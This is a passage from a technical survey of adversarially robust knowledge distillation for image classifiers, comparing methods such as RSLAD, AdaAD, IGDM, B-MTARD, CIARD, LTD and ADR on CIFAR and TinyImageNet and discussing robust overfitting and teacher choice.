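Either target alone gives about 51.8%, and using both adds 0.6 points. The sequential search fixes x'' first, then looks for the x' where the student's prediction differs most from T(x''). The joint search lets x'' change as the student's prediction changes. It gains 1.45 points of robust accuracy but loses 1.29 points of clean accuracy, so part of the gain may come from the usual trade-off between the two. The searches also differ in how they construct x'' and in the divergence they maximise.

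These differences are small, and Li and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. AdaAD reached 52.02% with the same teacher and student, so CGARD without its second target did no better than AdaAD. Li and colleagues do not report the experiment that would best explain the gain, which is replacing T(x'') with T(x) or the true label. Either replacement would make the second search unnecessary.

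### Choosing between T(x) and T(x')

How well T(x') works depends partly on the teacher's robustness. Maroto and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD, which uses T(x), and with AKD, which uses T(x'). They mixed in some of the true label in both methods and stopped the teachers' training early.

| Teacher | RSLAD, clean | RSLAD, AutoAttack | AKD, clean | AKD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
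| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 85.82% | 46.49% | 86.91% | 45.64% |
| Trained on attacks up to 2/255 | 85.40% | 46.51% | 86.25% | 46.13% |
| Trained on attacks up to 8/255 | 82.60% | 47.31% | 82.70% | 47.66% |

With ordinary teachers, using T(x') as the target lowers robustness by almost a point, probably because attacks on the student can easily fool these teachers. The difference shrinks with the slightly robust teacher and reverses with the fully robust one. The two methods also search for x' differently, so the target may not explain all of these differences.

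Experiments in ARD and in the certified training of Melis and colleagues changed only the target, and they favoured the teacher's output on the clean input, T(x), over its output on the perturbed input, T(x'). AdaAD beat RSLAD in most tests, but it changes both the target and the search for perturbed inputs. ARD's search attacks the true label, which makes T(x') a worse target when the attack transfers to the teacher. AdaAD's search tends to strengthen whatever answer the teacher already gives. T(x) is therefore the safer target with an ordinary attack on the true label, unless the loss also uses the true label to correct the teacher, as AKD does.

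## Added terms: input gradients and a second teacher for clean accuracy

Every loss so far compares the student's output with a target at x, at x' or at both. Several methods add a term to such a loss. In some, the term trains the student's output to change with the image in the same way as the teacher's. Others add a second teacher, an ordinary network, to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in robust training.

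### Why matching outputs leaves the slope free

Suppose a student and a robust teacher produce identical outputs for a clean photograph of a cat, with the cat logit 0.7 above the dog logit. An attack then moves the image to the edge of the ε limit, reducing the cat logit's lead by 0.3 in the teacher and 0.9 in the student. The teacher still predicts cat, but the student now predicts dog. A loss that compares the two networks only on the clean photograph would be zero despite this difference.

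Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, express this as a bound. Let J(x) be a network's input gradient, a table of how fast each logit changes with each input value, and let δ be the perturbation x' − x. For small δ,

$$\big\|z^T(x')-z^S(x')\big\|\;\lesssim\;\big\|z^T(x)-z^S(x)\big\|+\big\|\big(J^T(x)-J^S(x)\big)\,\delta\big\|$$

Matching outputs at x reduces only the first term on the right. ARD and RSLAD also train on x', but they still use T(x) as the target there, and T(x) contains no information about the teacher's slope.

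The obvious remedy is to add the difference between the student's and teacher's input gradients to the loss, as Shao and colleagues did. This takes a lot of computation because each input gradient requires a backward pass through a network, and the weight update then has to differentiate the student's gradient again. An earlier method, in *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019), also trains a discriminator network to distinguish the student's gradients from the teacher's, while training the student to make them harder to distinguish.

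A student can also train badly when it matches the teacher's gradients directly. Lee and colleagues added a direct gradient-matching term to ARD on CIFAR-100 and tried 13 weights for it. The best weight raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy only from 24.77% to 25.33%. The largest lowered it to 19.18% and cut clean accuracy from 61.51% to 43.22%. Large weights reduced the distance between the student's and teacher's gradients but hardly improved the angle between them, as would happen if the student's gradients shrank without turning towards the teacher's.

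### IGDM: gradients from output differences

Lee and colleagues' method, the indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM), never computes the gradients it matches. It starts from the first-order expansion of the logits on either side of x:

$$z(x+\delta)\approx z(x)+J(x)\,\delta,\qquad z(x-\delta)\approx z(x)-J(x)\,\delta$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes z(x) and leaves 2J(x)δ. Two ordinary forward passes therefore show how fast the logits change in the direction δ. IGDM computes this difference for both networks and adds a penalty to the base method's loss:

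$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}}+\lambda\,D\Big(z^S(x+\delta)-z^S(x-\delta),\;z^T(x+\delta)-z^T(x-\delta)\Big)$$

In the cat example, the teacher's lead changes by 0.6 between the two points and the student's by 1.8, so the penalty is no longer zero. D is a KL divergence, though squared or absolute error gave almost the same results. The weight λ grows steadily during training.

One value of δ constrains the gradients in only one direction, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions. But δ comes from the base method's attack, so it points in a direction where the student's output is easy to change, and it differs from one training step to the next.

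The expansion is useful only if the networks are nearly linear around x. For three robust CIFAR-100 teachers under random noise of up to 8/255, the linear approximation's error was 1.2% to 1.6% of the size of the output. These percentages slightly understate the relevant error, because IGDM uses the change in the output, which is smaller than the output itself. The approximation also held while a student trained with ARD, but it steadily worsened during ordinary training.

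### What IGDM adds to each loss

The main teacher was a WideResNet-28-10 with 38.83% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100. The table gives the students' AutoAttack accuracy on that dataset.

| Base method | ResNet-18, alone | ResNet-18, with IGDM | MobileNetV2, alone | MobileNetV2, with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 18.86% | 29.16% | 21.58% | 27.28% |
| TRADES | 22.02% | 25.50% | 20.62% | 22.05% |
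| ARD | 24.77% | 28.79% | 24.33% | 27.50% |
| RSLAD | 26.76% | 29.78% | 26.18% | 29.32% |
| AdaAD | 28.06% | 30.32% | 23.80% | 27.43% |

The best ResNet-18 uses AdaAD as its base method and gains 2.3 points, while the best MobileNetV2 uses RSLAD and gains 3.1. Clean accuracy falls by half a point in one case and stays level or rises in all the others.

The first row is the most surprising because the ResNet-18 beats AdaAD alone, even though adversarial training uses hard labels and the teacher contributes only its output differences. The ten-point gain is exaggerated, since Huang and colleagues got 24.99% from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but 29.16% is a good result whatever the baseline.

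IGDM also helps a student benefit from a stronger teacher. With RSLAD alone, a ResNet-18 reached 26.94% when trained with a second teacher at 30.57%, slightly more than with the 38.83% teacher. Adding IGDM raised the student to 28.51% with the weaker teacher and 29.78% with the stronger one. Gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, IGDM raised a ResNet-18 from 52.13% to 53.10% when added to RSLAD and from 52.79% to 54.02% when added to AdaAD.

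Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty in ARD by replacing the teacher's difference with zero, which makes the penalty resemble the second term of TRADES. An adversarially trained teacher's output changes little near x, so the difference might be small enough to leave out. With zero in its place, the best AutoAttack accuracy was 25.98%, compared with 28.79% using the teacher's real differences, and clean accuracy fell by more than nine points. The student evidently benefits from learning how the teacher's output changes, and training it only to keep its own output flat works much less well.

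AdaAD's optional clean term lets the student match the teacher at both x and x', which in principle would also match the teacher's slope between them. But giving the two points equal weight produced 27.24% and left the gradients no better aligned, probably because the student never matches the teacher exactly at either point. IGDM's subtraction cancels any error that is the same at both points, so its penalty applies only to the slope.

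Lee and colleagues tuned λ by grid search for each combination of method, dataset and networks but left the base methods at their published settings. This uneven tuning favours IGDM. For ARD the advantage must be small, because every λ from 20 to 300 gave results between 27.85% and 28.79%.

IGDM can also replace the slowest part of AdaAD, the search through the teacher. The times below are for one pass through the CIFAR-100 training set with a ResNet-18 student.

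| Method | Search | AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaAD | student and teacher | 28.06% | 10.62 |
| AdaAD | student only | 25.62% | 2.26 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | student and teacher | 30.32% | 11.21 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | student only | 29.34% | 3.36 |

With IGDM and an ordinary attack on the student, training takes about a third of AdaAD's time and gives a more robust network.

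### Matching features without an attack

Distillation can also use a network's internal features. *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) matches the student's features to the teacher's without generating any adversarial examples. For each block of layers, it takes the largest value in every channel, scales the resulting vector to unit length, and penalises the squared distance between the student's vector and the teacher's. Each training image is a blend of two clean images.

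A WideResNet-34-10 student reached 90.76% clean accuracy and 53.93% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for the same architecture trained with TRADES. Soft labels without the feature term gave almost no robustness (0.21% under PGD with 100 steps). Awais and colleagues gave hard labels a 5% weight, which may explain this, since Goldblum and colleagues found the same weight very damaging on clean images.

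The method works much worse on the small networks that robust distillation is mainly meant for. Awais and colleagues distilled a WideResNet-28-10 into a WideResNet-16-5, about an eighth of its size, and got 36.95% accuracy under PGD-20, while adversarial training gave 48.11%. With the tiny WideResNet-10-1, the figures were 1.15% and 38.85%. IGDM, which keeps the attack in training, made MobileNetV2 more robust with all five base methods, by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

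### Two teachers with conflicting targets

A robust teacher's own clean accuracy limits what a student can learn from it. The TRADES WideResNet-34-10 that many experiments use gets 84.9% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary ResNet-56 gets 93.2%. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, used both. With C for the ordinary, or clean, teacher, the loss is

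$$w_C\,\mathrm{KL}\big(C(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)+w_T\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

and x' comes from an attack on the student with the true label.

The targets conflict because x and x' are almost the same image. Suppose the clean teacher gives a photograph probabilities of 0.98 for cat and 0.01 for dog, and the robust teacher gives the perturbed version 0.60 and 0.30. To match both, the student's logit for cat must go from 4.6 above its logit for dog to only 0.7 above it within the ε limit, and an attacker needs that kind of steep slope. When the robust teacher misclassifies the image, the two targets have different top classes. A student that matches both then changes its prediction between x and x', so by definition it is not robust on that image.

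Their first version, multi-teacher adversarial robustness distillation (MTARD, 2022), balances the two terms by how fast the student learns from each. Let ℓ_C and ℓ_T be the current losses divided by their values at the start of training. After every batch,

$$w_C\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,w_C+\eta\,\frac{\ell_C}{\ell_C+\ell_T}$$

with η = 0.025, and w_T is the remainder. If the clean loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the robust loss to 60%, the fraction is 0.25. The clean teacher's weight then drifts down towards 0.25, and the robust teacher's rises.

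The balanced version, B-MTARD, also adjusts the teachers' temperatures. After each batch, it raises the temperature of the teacher with the lower entropy by 0.001 and lowers the other's by the same amount, keeping both between 1 and 10. On CIFAR-10, the clean teacher's entropy was about 0.05 without balancing and 1.05 with it, while the robust teacher's stayed close to 1. So in practice the balancing mainly softens the clean teacher's labels, which also reduces the difference between the two teachers' targets.

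### CIARD: a push away from the clean teacher

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CIARD*, kept the two terms and subtracted a third:

$$\rho\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^{\tau}(x')\,\|\,C^{\tau}(x')\big),\qquad \tau=4$$

Because of the minus sign, training increases this divergence. The term applies only to images whose perturbed version the clean teacher misclassifies, so it pushes the student away from wrong answers but not specifically toward the right one. If the clean teacher classifies a perturbed cat as a dog and assigns truck the lowest probability, the term rewards the student most for predicting truck, and only the robust teacher's term prevents that.

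The robust teacher stays fixed for the first 50 of 300 epochs, then trains on the student's adversarial images with the true labels. This addresses the decline in teacher accuracy that IAD and PeerAiD also tried to address. Training the teacher increased the time per epoch from 111 to 141 seconds.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, retraining the teacher mainly improved clean accuracy, which rose from 87.76% to 88.63%, while accuracy under PGD-20 rose by only 0.2 points. The push then added 0.5 points under PGD-20 and 0.2 on clean images. Lu and colleagues also found that the clean teacher became more accurate on perturbed images during training. Its weights were frozen, so the images must have changed, and attacks on the student presumably transferred to that teacher less well.

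The main text of *CIARD* (2025) describes a search for the image on which the student and the clean teacher disagree most, but the algorithm in the supplement uses an ordinary attack on the true label. This leaves it unclear which version to implement when reproducing the method.

### The attack decides which method looks best

The next table compares ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. All five methods used the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 as the robust teacher. FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign method.

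| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.11% | 58.40% | 50.93% | 48.20% |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 60.41% | 53.94% | 50.98% |
| MTARD | 87.36% | 61.20% | 50.73% | 46.18% |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 61.42% | 51.68% | 47.44% |
| CIARD | 88.87% | 61.88% | 51.70% | 48.88% |

Under FGSM, all three two-teacher methods beat RSLAD. They trail it by two to three points under PGD-20 and by two to five under AutoAttack. A weak attack changes few answers, so a model that is more accurate on clean images keeps much of its advantage. Under Square Attack with only 100 queries, Zhao and colleagues found B-MTARD seven points ahead of RSLAD. CIARD's main results use FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the same 100-query Square Attack. Its AutoAttack results are in the supplement and cover only CIFAR-10.

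CIARD improves on ARD in every column, with almost five points more clean accuracy. Compared with RSLAD, using a second teacher raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness, and the amount of robustness lost per point of clean accuracy gained depends on the dataset and the student.

| Dataset and student | RSLAD, clean | RSLAD, AutoAttack | B-MTARD, clean | B-MTARD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
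| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 83.20% | 50.23% | 89.09% | 44.58% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.25% | 26.50% | 65.08% | 23.98% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 59.01% | 26.33% | 66.13% | 24.01% |
| TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 48.78% | 17.11% | 56.81% | 17.71% |

The trade-off is poor for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, where each added point of clean accuracy lowers robustness by almost a point. It is much better on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, B-MTARD scores higher on both measures, although ARD is more robust than either method, at 19.91%.

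Zhao et al. and Lu et al. rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, CIARD has the highest average under AutoAttack (68.9%), followed by B-MTARD (67.8%) and RSLAD (67.5%). The harmonic mean, which penalises a large gap between the two accuracies, puts RSLAD first (63.4%), followed by CIARD (63.1%) and B-MTARD (61.7%). The ranking therefore depends on how much weight each kind of accuracy is given.

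Distillation can also raise clean accuracy without a clean teacher. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an AdaAD student trained with a robust WideResNet-34-10 teacher was about two points less accurate than CIARD's student on clean images but one point more robust under AutoAttack. The two methods used different teachers, however, so the comparison is not exact.

### Two teachers in information-bottleneck distillation

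*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds a clean teacher to information bottleneck distillation (IBD, 2023). An information bottleneck is a representation that keeps what an input reveals about its label and discards as much of the rest as possible. IBD approximates this with soft labels and a penalty on the difference between the robust teacher's and the student's features on x'. Learned weights determine which teacher layer guides which student layer.

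Their double distillation takes the soft labels for clean images from the clean teacher and leaves the feature term unchanged. Joint distillation also matches the clean teacher's features on x. Both methods fix the weight at 0.1 for the clean teacher's terms and 0.9 for the robust teacher's. The students are PreActResNet-18s.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
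|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 58.05% | 28.39% |
| B-MTARD | 89.52% | 45.12% | 65.25% | 23.06% |
| IBD | 83.62% | 51.78% | 58.28% | 29.04% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% | 59.09% | 28.26% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 59.45% | 28.79% |

Joint distillation keeps nearly all of IBD's robustness and adds 0.4 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. These gains are small given that training takes about 1.5 times as long, and Takahashi and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs.

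Replacing the fixed weights in joint distillation with B-MTARD's automatic balancing of weights and temperatures raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.02% to 86.77% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 51.89% to 47.14%. Both versions used the same teachers and features, so most of the difference between B-MTARD and the more robust methods may come from how much influence the clean teacher has.

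Joint distillation from two teachers works better for larger students. Compared with IBD, a student with about 21 million weights gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.2 points under AutoAttack, while a student with one million weights gained 0.7 and lost 0.7.

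## Self-distillation: soft labels from the model itself

A teacher can improve a student without being larger. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, an average of earlier copies, or another network with the same architecture. Goldblum and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 44.46% accuracy under PGD-20 as the ARD teacher for another ResNet-18. The student reached 51.21%, and this gain of almost seven points cannot come from extra capacity in the teacher, since both networks have the same architecture.

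A weak teacher probably explains much of the gain, though. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 50.64% accuracy under the same attack without a separate teacher. Self-distillation adds about one point over stronger baselines, as it did when ResNet-18s taught other ResNet-18s with RSLAD and AKD.

The benefit is often larger at the end of training, when networks trained on hard labels show robust overfitting. The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint that did best under attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tried several other remedies, including regularisation and data augmentation, and found that none improved significantly on early stopping alone. A self-distillation method therefore has to beat the best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training, which is much harder than beating the last one.

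### Learned smoothening

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, proposed using distillation and weight averaging together to reduce robust overfitting. Distillation smooths the network's logits, and weight averaging smooths its weights by combining them from several points in training. Their published code loads two ResNet-18 teachers for a ResNet-18 student, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially and saved at its most robust epoch.

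For a single teacher, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, write the loss of this kind of training as

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x')\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x')\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x')\big)$$

At a temperature of 1, this amounts to the loss that Maroto and colleagues later used in AKD.

Wei and colleagues report a seven-point gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 41% to 48%. The 41% appears to have been measured at the end of a long training run, because Zi and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 ended at about 41% under AutoAttack. If so, early stopping alone would have recovered much of the gain.

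Chen and colleagues tested the combination on five datasets and with three kinds of adversarial training, including TRADES. They also attacked their networks with images made against other networks, and concluded that gradient masking did not explain the gains.

### Low Temperature Distillation

Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, used an ordinary network as the teacher, with the same architecture as the student. Their method, Low Temperature Distillation, changes one part of TRADES:

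$$\mathrm{CE}\big(T^{\tau}(x),S(x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

The teacher's softened prediction replaces the hard label on the clean image, and the TRADES penalty is unchanged, with λ at about 6. The attack that finds x' still uses the true label.

The temperature has to suit the teacher. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is so confident that its labels at τ = 1 are almost hard, while a very high temperature makes them almost uniform and hides which classes resemble each other. Chen and Lee illustrate the trade-off with two classes and a student that reproduces its label exactly. Softening the label from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.99, 0.01) brings it closer to the truth, measured by cross-entropy, if the second class's true probability is above 0.004, as it would be for many slightly ambiguous images. Softening it further, from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.75, 0.25), helps only if that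 probability is above about 0.22, which is rare.

Chen and Lee also try to avoid the gradient masking that made defensive distillation look robust. They apply the temperature only to the teacher. The student trains and runs at τ = 1, so it isn't trained to inflate its logits.

The next table compares their networks with published models from RobustBench. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a training method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the input images. The limit on image perturbations is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

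| Dataset and network | Published model, clean | Published model, AutoAttack | With LTD, clean | With LTD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 85.63% | 55.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 85.21% | 56.90% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 60.38% | 28.86% | 64.32% | 31.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 62.40% | 36.82% |
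| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 68.10% | 42.08% |

The gain over TRADES on CIFAR-10 is partly due to something other than softer labels, as a test of different temperatures shows.

| Teacher's temperature | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 8 | 85.23% | 54.63% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
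| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

At τ = 1, where the teacher's labels are nearly hard, the student is already 1.3 points more robust than the published TRADES model. Training settings probably account for most of that gain, since Pang and colleagues reached 53.94% with the same architecture by tuning those settings. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 adds only 0.7 points, about as much as LTD adds to AWP and as uniform label smoothing added to adversarial training.

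The bottom row shows that gradient masking can occur even with a fixed student temperature. At τ = 15, the student withstood almost every attack during training but none of AutoAttack. A likely cause is that the soft labels call for small logit gaps. If the teacher's true-class logit leads by 10, the student needs a lead of 2 to match the label at τ = 5, but only 0.67 at τ = 15. Label smoothing of 0.9 requires a lead of 0.75, and Fu and colleagues' network with that much smoothing also collapsed under strong attacks.

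Ordinary teachers work badly in RSLAD, which uses T(x) as the target for both x and x'. LTD uses T(x) only for the clean image and relies on the TRADES penalty for robustness. Chen and Lee also tried an adversarially trained teacher, but rejected it because the student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 82%.

LTD networks later became popular teachers for smaller students. One of them is the WideResNet-34-20 that taught AdaAD's best student.

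### Annealed self-distillation

Both methods so far need at least one trained teacher before the student can start. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, build the teacher during training instead. Their method, ADR, keeps a running average of the student's weights. After each update, the average moves a small step towards the student:

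$$\theta_T\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_T+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_S$$

θ_S and θ_T are the student and teacher weights. With γ = 0.995, the value Wu and colleagues use for weight averaging, the teacher mostly reflects the last 200 updates, or about half an epoch on CIFAR-10.

The teacher's predictions are poor at first, so ADR starts with a high temperature, which makes them nearly uniform, and lowers it as training proceeds. It then mixes the softened prediction with the true label:

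$$\lambda_x\,T^{\tau}(x)+(1-\lambda_x)\,y,\qquad \lambda_x=\lambda-\Big(\max_k T_k^{\tau}(x)-T_y^{\tau}(x)\Big)$$

The base weight λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 on the CIFAR datasets. When the teacher predicts the correct class, the bracketed term is zero and λ_x equals λ. When the teacher is wrong, the true label gains weight in proportion to the size of the mistake. ADR sets λ_x to zero if the formula gives a negative value.

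Suppose λ is 0.95 and the teacher gives a cat photograph the probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02) for cat, dog, deer and truck. The target is then about (0.62, 0.29, 0.08, 0.02). If the teacher instead gives cat 0.30 and dog 0.60, λ_x falls to 0.65 and the target becomes about (0.55, 0.39, 0.05, 0.01). This target still reflects the resemblance to a dog, but cat has the highest probability. The formula guarantees that the true class ranks first for any image.

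ADR uses this target both to find x' and to update the weights. Wu and colleagues justify using the same target for x and x' by comparing how much a network's output changes under ten-step PGD. The average divergence between predictions before and after the attack was over 50 times larger for an ordinary network than for a robust one.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18s trained with and without ADR. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

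| Dataset | Base method | Best, hard labels | Best, ADR | Last, hard labels | Last, ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 48.81% | 50.38% | 43.19% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.10% | 51.02% | 48.17% | 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 24.95% | 26.87% | 19.66% | 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.71% | 26.42% | 23.78% | 25.15% |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial training | 18.06% | 19.46% | 15.86% | 18.83% |
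| TinyImageNet | TRADES | 17.35% | 19.17% | 16.40% | 18.86% |

ADR raises robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points at the best checkpoint and by 1.4 to 4.6 points at the last. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rises in five of the six cases and falls by 0.1 points in the other, so the usual trade-off with clean accuracy doesn't explain the gains.

ADR reduces robust overfitting but doesn't replace early stopping. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the last ADR checkpoint is still 1.6 points worse than the best hard-label checkpoint. TRADES overfits less even without ADR, and with ADR its last checkpoint beats the best hard-label checkpoint on all three datasets.

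Softer labels alone may explain some of the improvement at the best checkpoint, but ADR's gain on CIFAR-10 was about twice what Pang and colleagues got from uniform smoothing. ADR with TRADES also reached 51.02%, close to the 51.49% that RSLAD reached with a much larger teacher. The two experiments used different training schedules, but a large robust teacher seems to add little here beyond what a network can get from averaging its own weights.

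### Teachers from the best and the last epoch

In self-distillation, it matters when the teacher stops training. Lee and Chung (2026) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and saved it at its most robust epoch, typically between 100 and 120, and again at the end. They then trained new ResNet-18 students with ARD, using each saved model as a teacher. The best-epoch teacher suppressed the students' robust overfitting, while the last-epoch teacher made it worse.

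Both teachers come from the same training run, so differences in architecture, data or training method cannot explain the result. But the late teacher is less robust on test images than the early one, and it has fitted the training images more closely, which makes its labels for them more confident. Lee and Chung attribute the result to confident labels for images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. Seguin and colleagues' clean-image experiments with late teachers also suggest that label confidence is the cause.

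The result supports Chen and colleagues' use of a teacher from its most robust epoch. It may also explain why ADR doesn't eliminate overfitting. ADR's teacher lags only slightly behind the student, so when the student starts to overfit, the teacher soon does too. By then the schedule has lowered the temperature and given the teacher more weight.

### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues offer an explanation for why soft labels reduce overfitting. A network detects some features that belong to only one class and others that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. A wheel helps to distinguish an automobile from a frog, but it also raises the truck logit, and a hard label for automobile penalises any probability given to truck. Early in training the loss is high and both kinds of feature reduce it. Later, the network can reduce the loss further only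 by relying less on wheels and more on features that no other class has. This leaves it with less other evidence when an attack disturbs those features. With a soft label that gives truck some probability, the network can reduce the loss without relying less on wheels.

To measure this, Wei and colleagues use the last layer, where each class's logit is a weighted sum of the network's internal features. For each class, they list each feature's average contribution to that class's logit over perturbed test images of the class. The cosine similarity between two classes' lists shows how much the network relies on the same features for both. The sum of the positive similarities over all pairs is called the class attribution similarity (CAS). With ten classes and each pair counted in both directions, the maximum is 90.

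They trained PreActResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with three perturbation limits.

| Training limit | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

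In each row, CAS and robust accuracy rise and then fall together. The network with the largest drop in CAS also loses the most robustness. At a limit of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, Wei and colleagues saw no significant difference in CAS between the best and last checkpoints. They found the same late decline on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and in a vision transformer. When they trained with distillation, the best and last checkpoints relied on shared features to a similar extent.

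They also mapped the image regions that mattered most to each checkpoint. For one perturbed image of an automobile, the best checkpoint used the whole car, including a wheel, and classified it correctly. The last checkpoint used only the rounded roof and misclassified it.

A small mathematical model with three classes shows why an attack makes shared features harmful. Each class has one feature of its own and shares a different feature with each of the other two classes. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ when present and is zero when absent. The network is linear, with weight w₁ on every class's own feature and w₂ on every shared one.

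Take an image of class 1. The feature it shares with class 2 raises both classes' scores equally, so the lead over class 2 depends on the feature it shares with class 3, and the other way round. The attacker goes after whichever lead is smaller, and can take 2ε off each feature's contribution by lowering it and raising its rival. The smaller of two such features averages μ − σ/√π, so the expected worst-case lead is

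$$w_1\,(\mu-2\varepsilon)+w_2\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}-2\varepsilon\Big)$$

Training increases this lead but penalizes large weights, so w₂ stays above zero only while the second bracket is positive. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the network drops the shared features once ε exceeds about 0.36, but keeps the exclusive ones up to 0.5. Yet Wei and colleagues prove that raising w₂ from zero towards w₁ always makes the network more likely to classify a new image correctly under attack. Label smoothing helps because it rewards the network for giving the wrong classes some score, which only the shared features can do in this model. The network then keeps those features at larger ε and gives them more weight.

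The model's three classes are interchangeable, so the proof uses uniform smoothing in place of distillation. The model therefore doesn't explain why a robust teacher's labels reduced overfitting more than uniform smoothing did in Zi and colleagues' tests. Wei and colleagues' account is compatible with this difference, because real classes share features unevenly and a teacher's label can give truck a higher probability than frog, but the theorems don't cover that case.

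The measurements are also only correlations. CAS cannot fully explain robustness, since at 8/255 the last checkpoint has a much lower score than the network at epoch 10 but is still almost six points more robust. A stronger test would preserve the shared features by some means other than softer labels and check whether the overfitting disappears.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2022) attributes robust overfitting to label errors. An attack that makes a cat look slightly more like a dog changes the correct probabilities for the image, but adversarial training keeps the clean image's label. The network eventually memorises these slightly wrong labels. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also links overfitting to the memorisation of noisy labels, and uses self-distilled models to correct them. Overfitting could involve both memorised labels and lost features, because memorising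 hard labels for ambiguous images could also lead a network to drop the features that make them ambiguous.

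## Why some highly robust teachers produce weak students

The most robust public teacher for CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-94-16 at the top of RobustBench, is one of the worst to distil from. It has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, but when Lee and Chung distilled it into a ResNet-18 with the RSLAD loss for their 2025 paper, the student reached only 44.07%. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with LTD has just 56.94% accuracy, but its student reached 52.21%. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%, which is also higher than the result from the most robust teacher.

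### Teacher size explains little

The older explanation is that a small student cannot imitate a teacher that is much larger and more complex. Zi and colleagues proposed this to explain robust saturation, the slight decline they saw when they used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 with teachers larger than a WideResNet-34-10. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 51.49%, but was 50.27% with a WideResNet-70-16, the most robust of their six teachers. However, the teachers differed in more than size, since the four smaller ones were trained with TRADES and the two largest were another group's models. In *MMARD*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with ARD and RSLAD, using four teachers and 50 training epochs, and also attributed the result to the gap in capacity between teacher and student.

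Lee and Chung tested 15 teachers, and their results fit that explanation badly. The table lists nine of the teachers from largest to smallest, with the AutoAttack accuracy of each one's RSLAD student.

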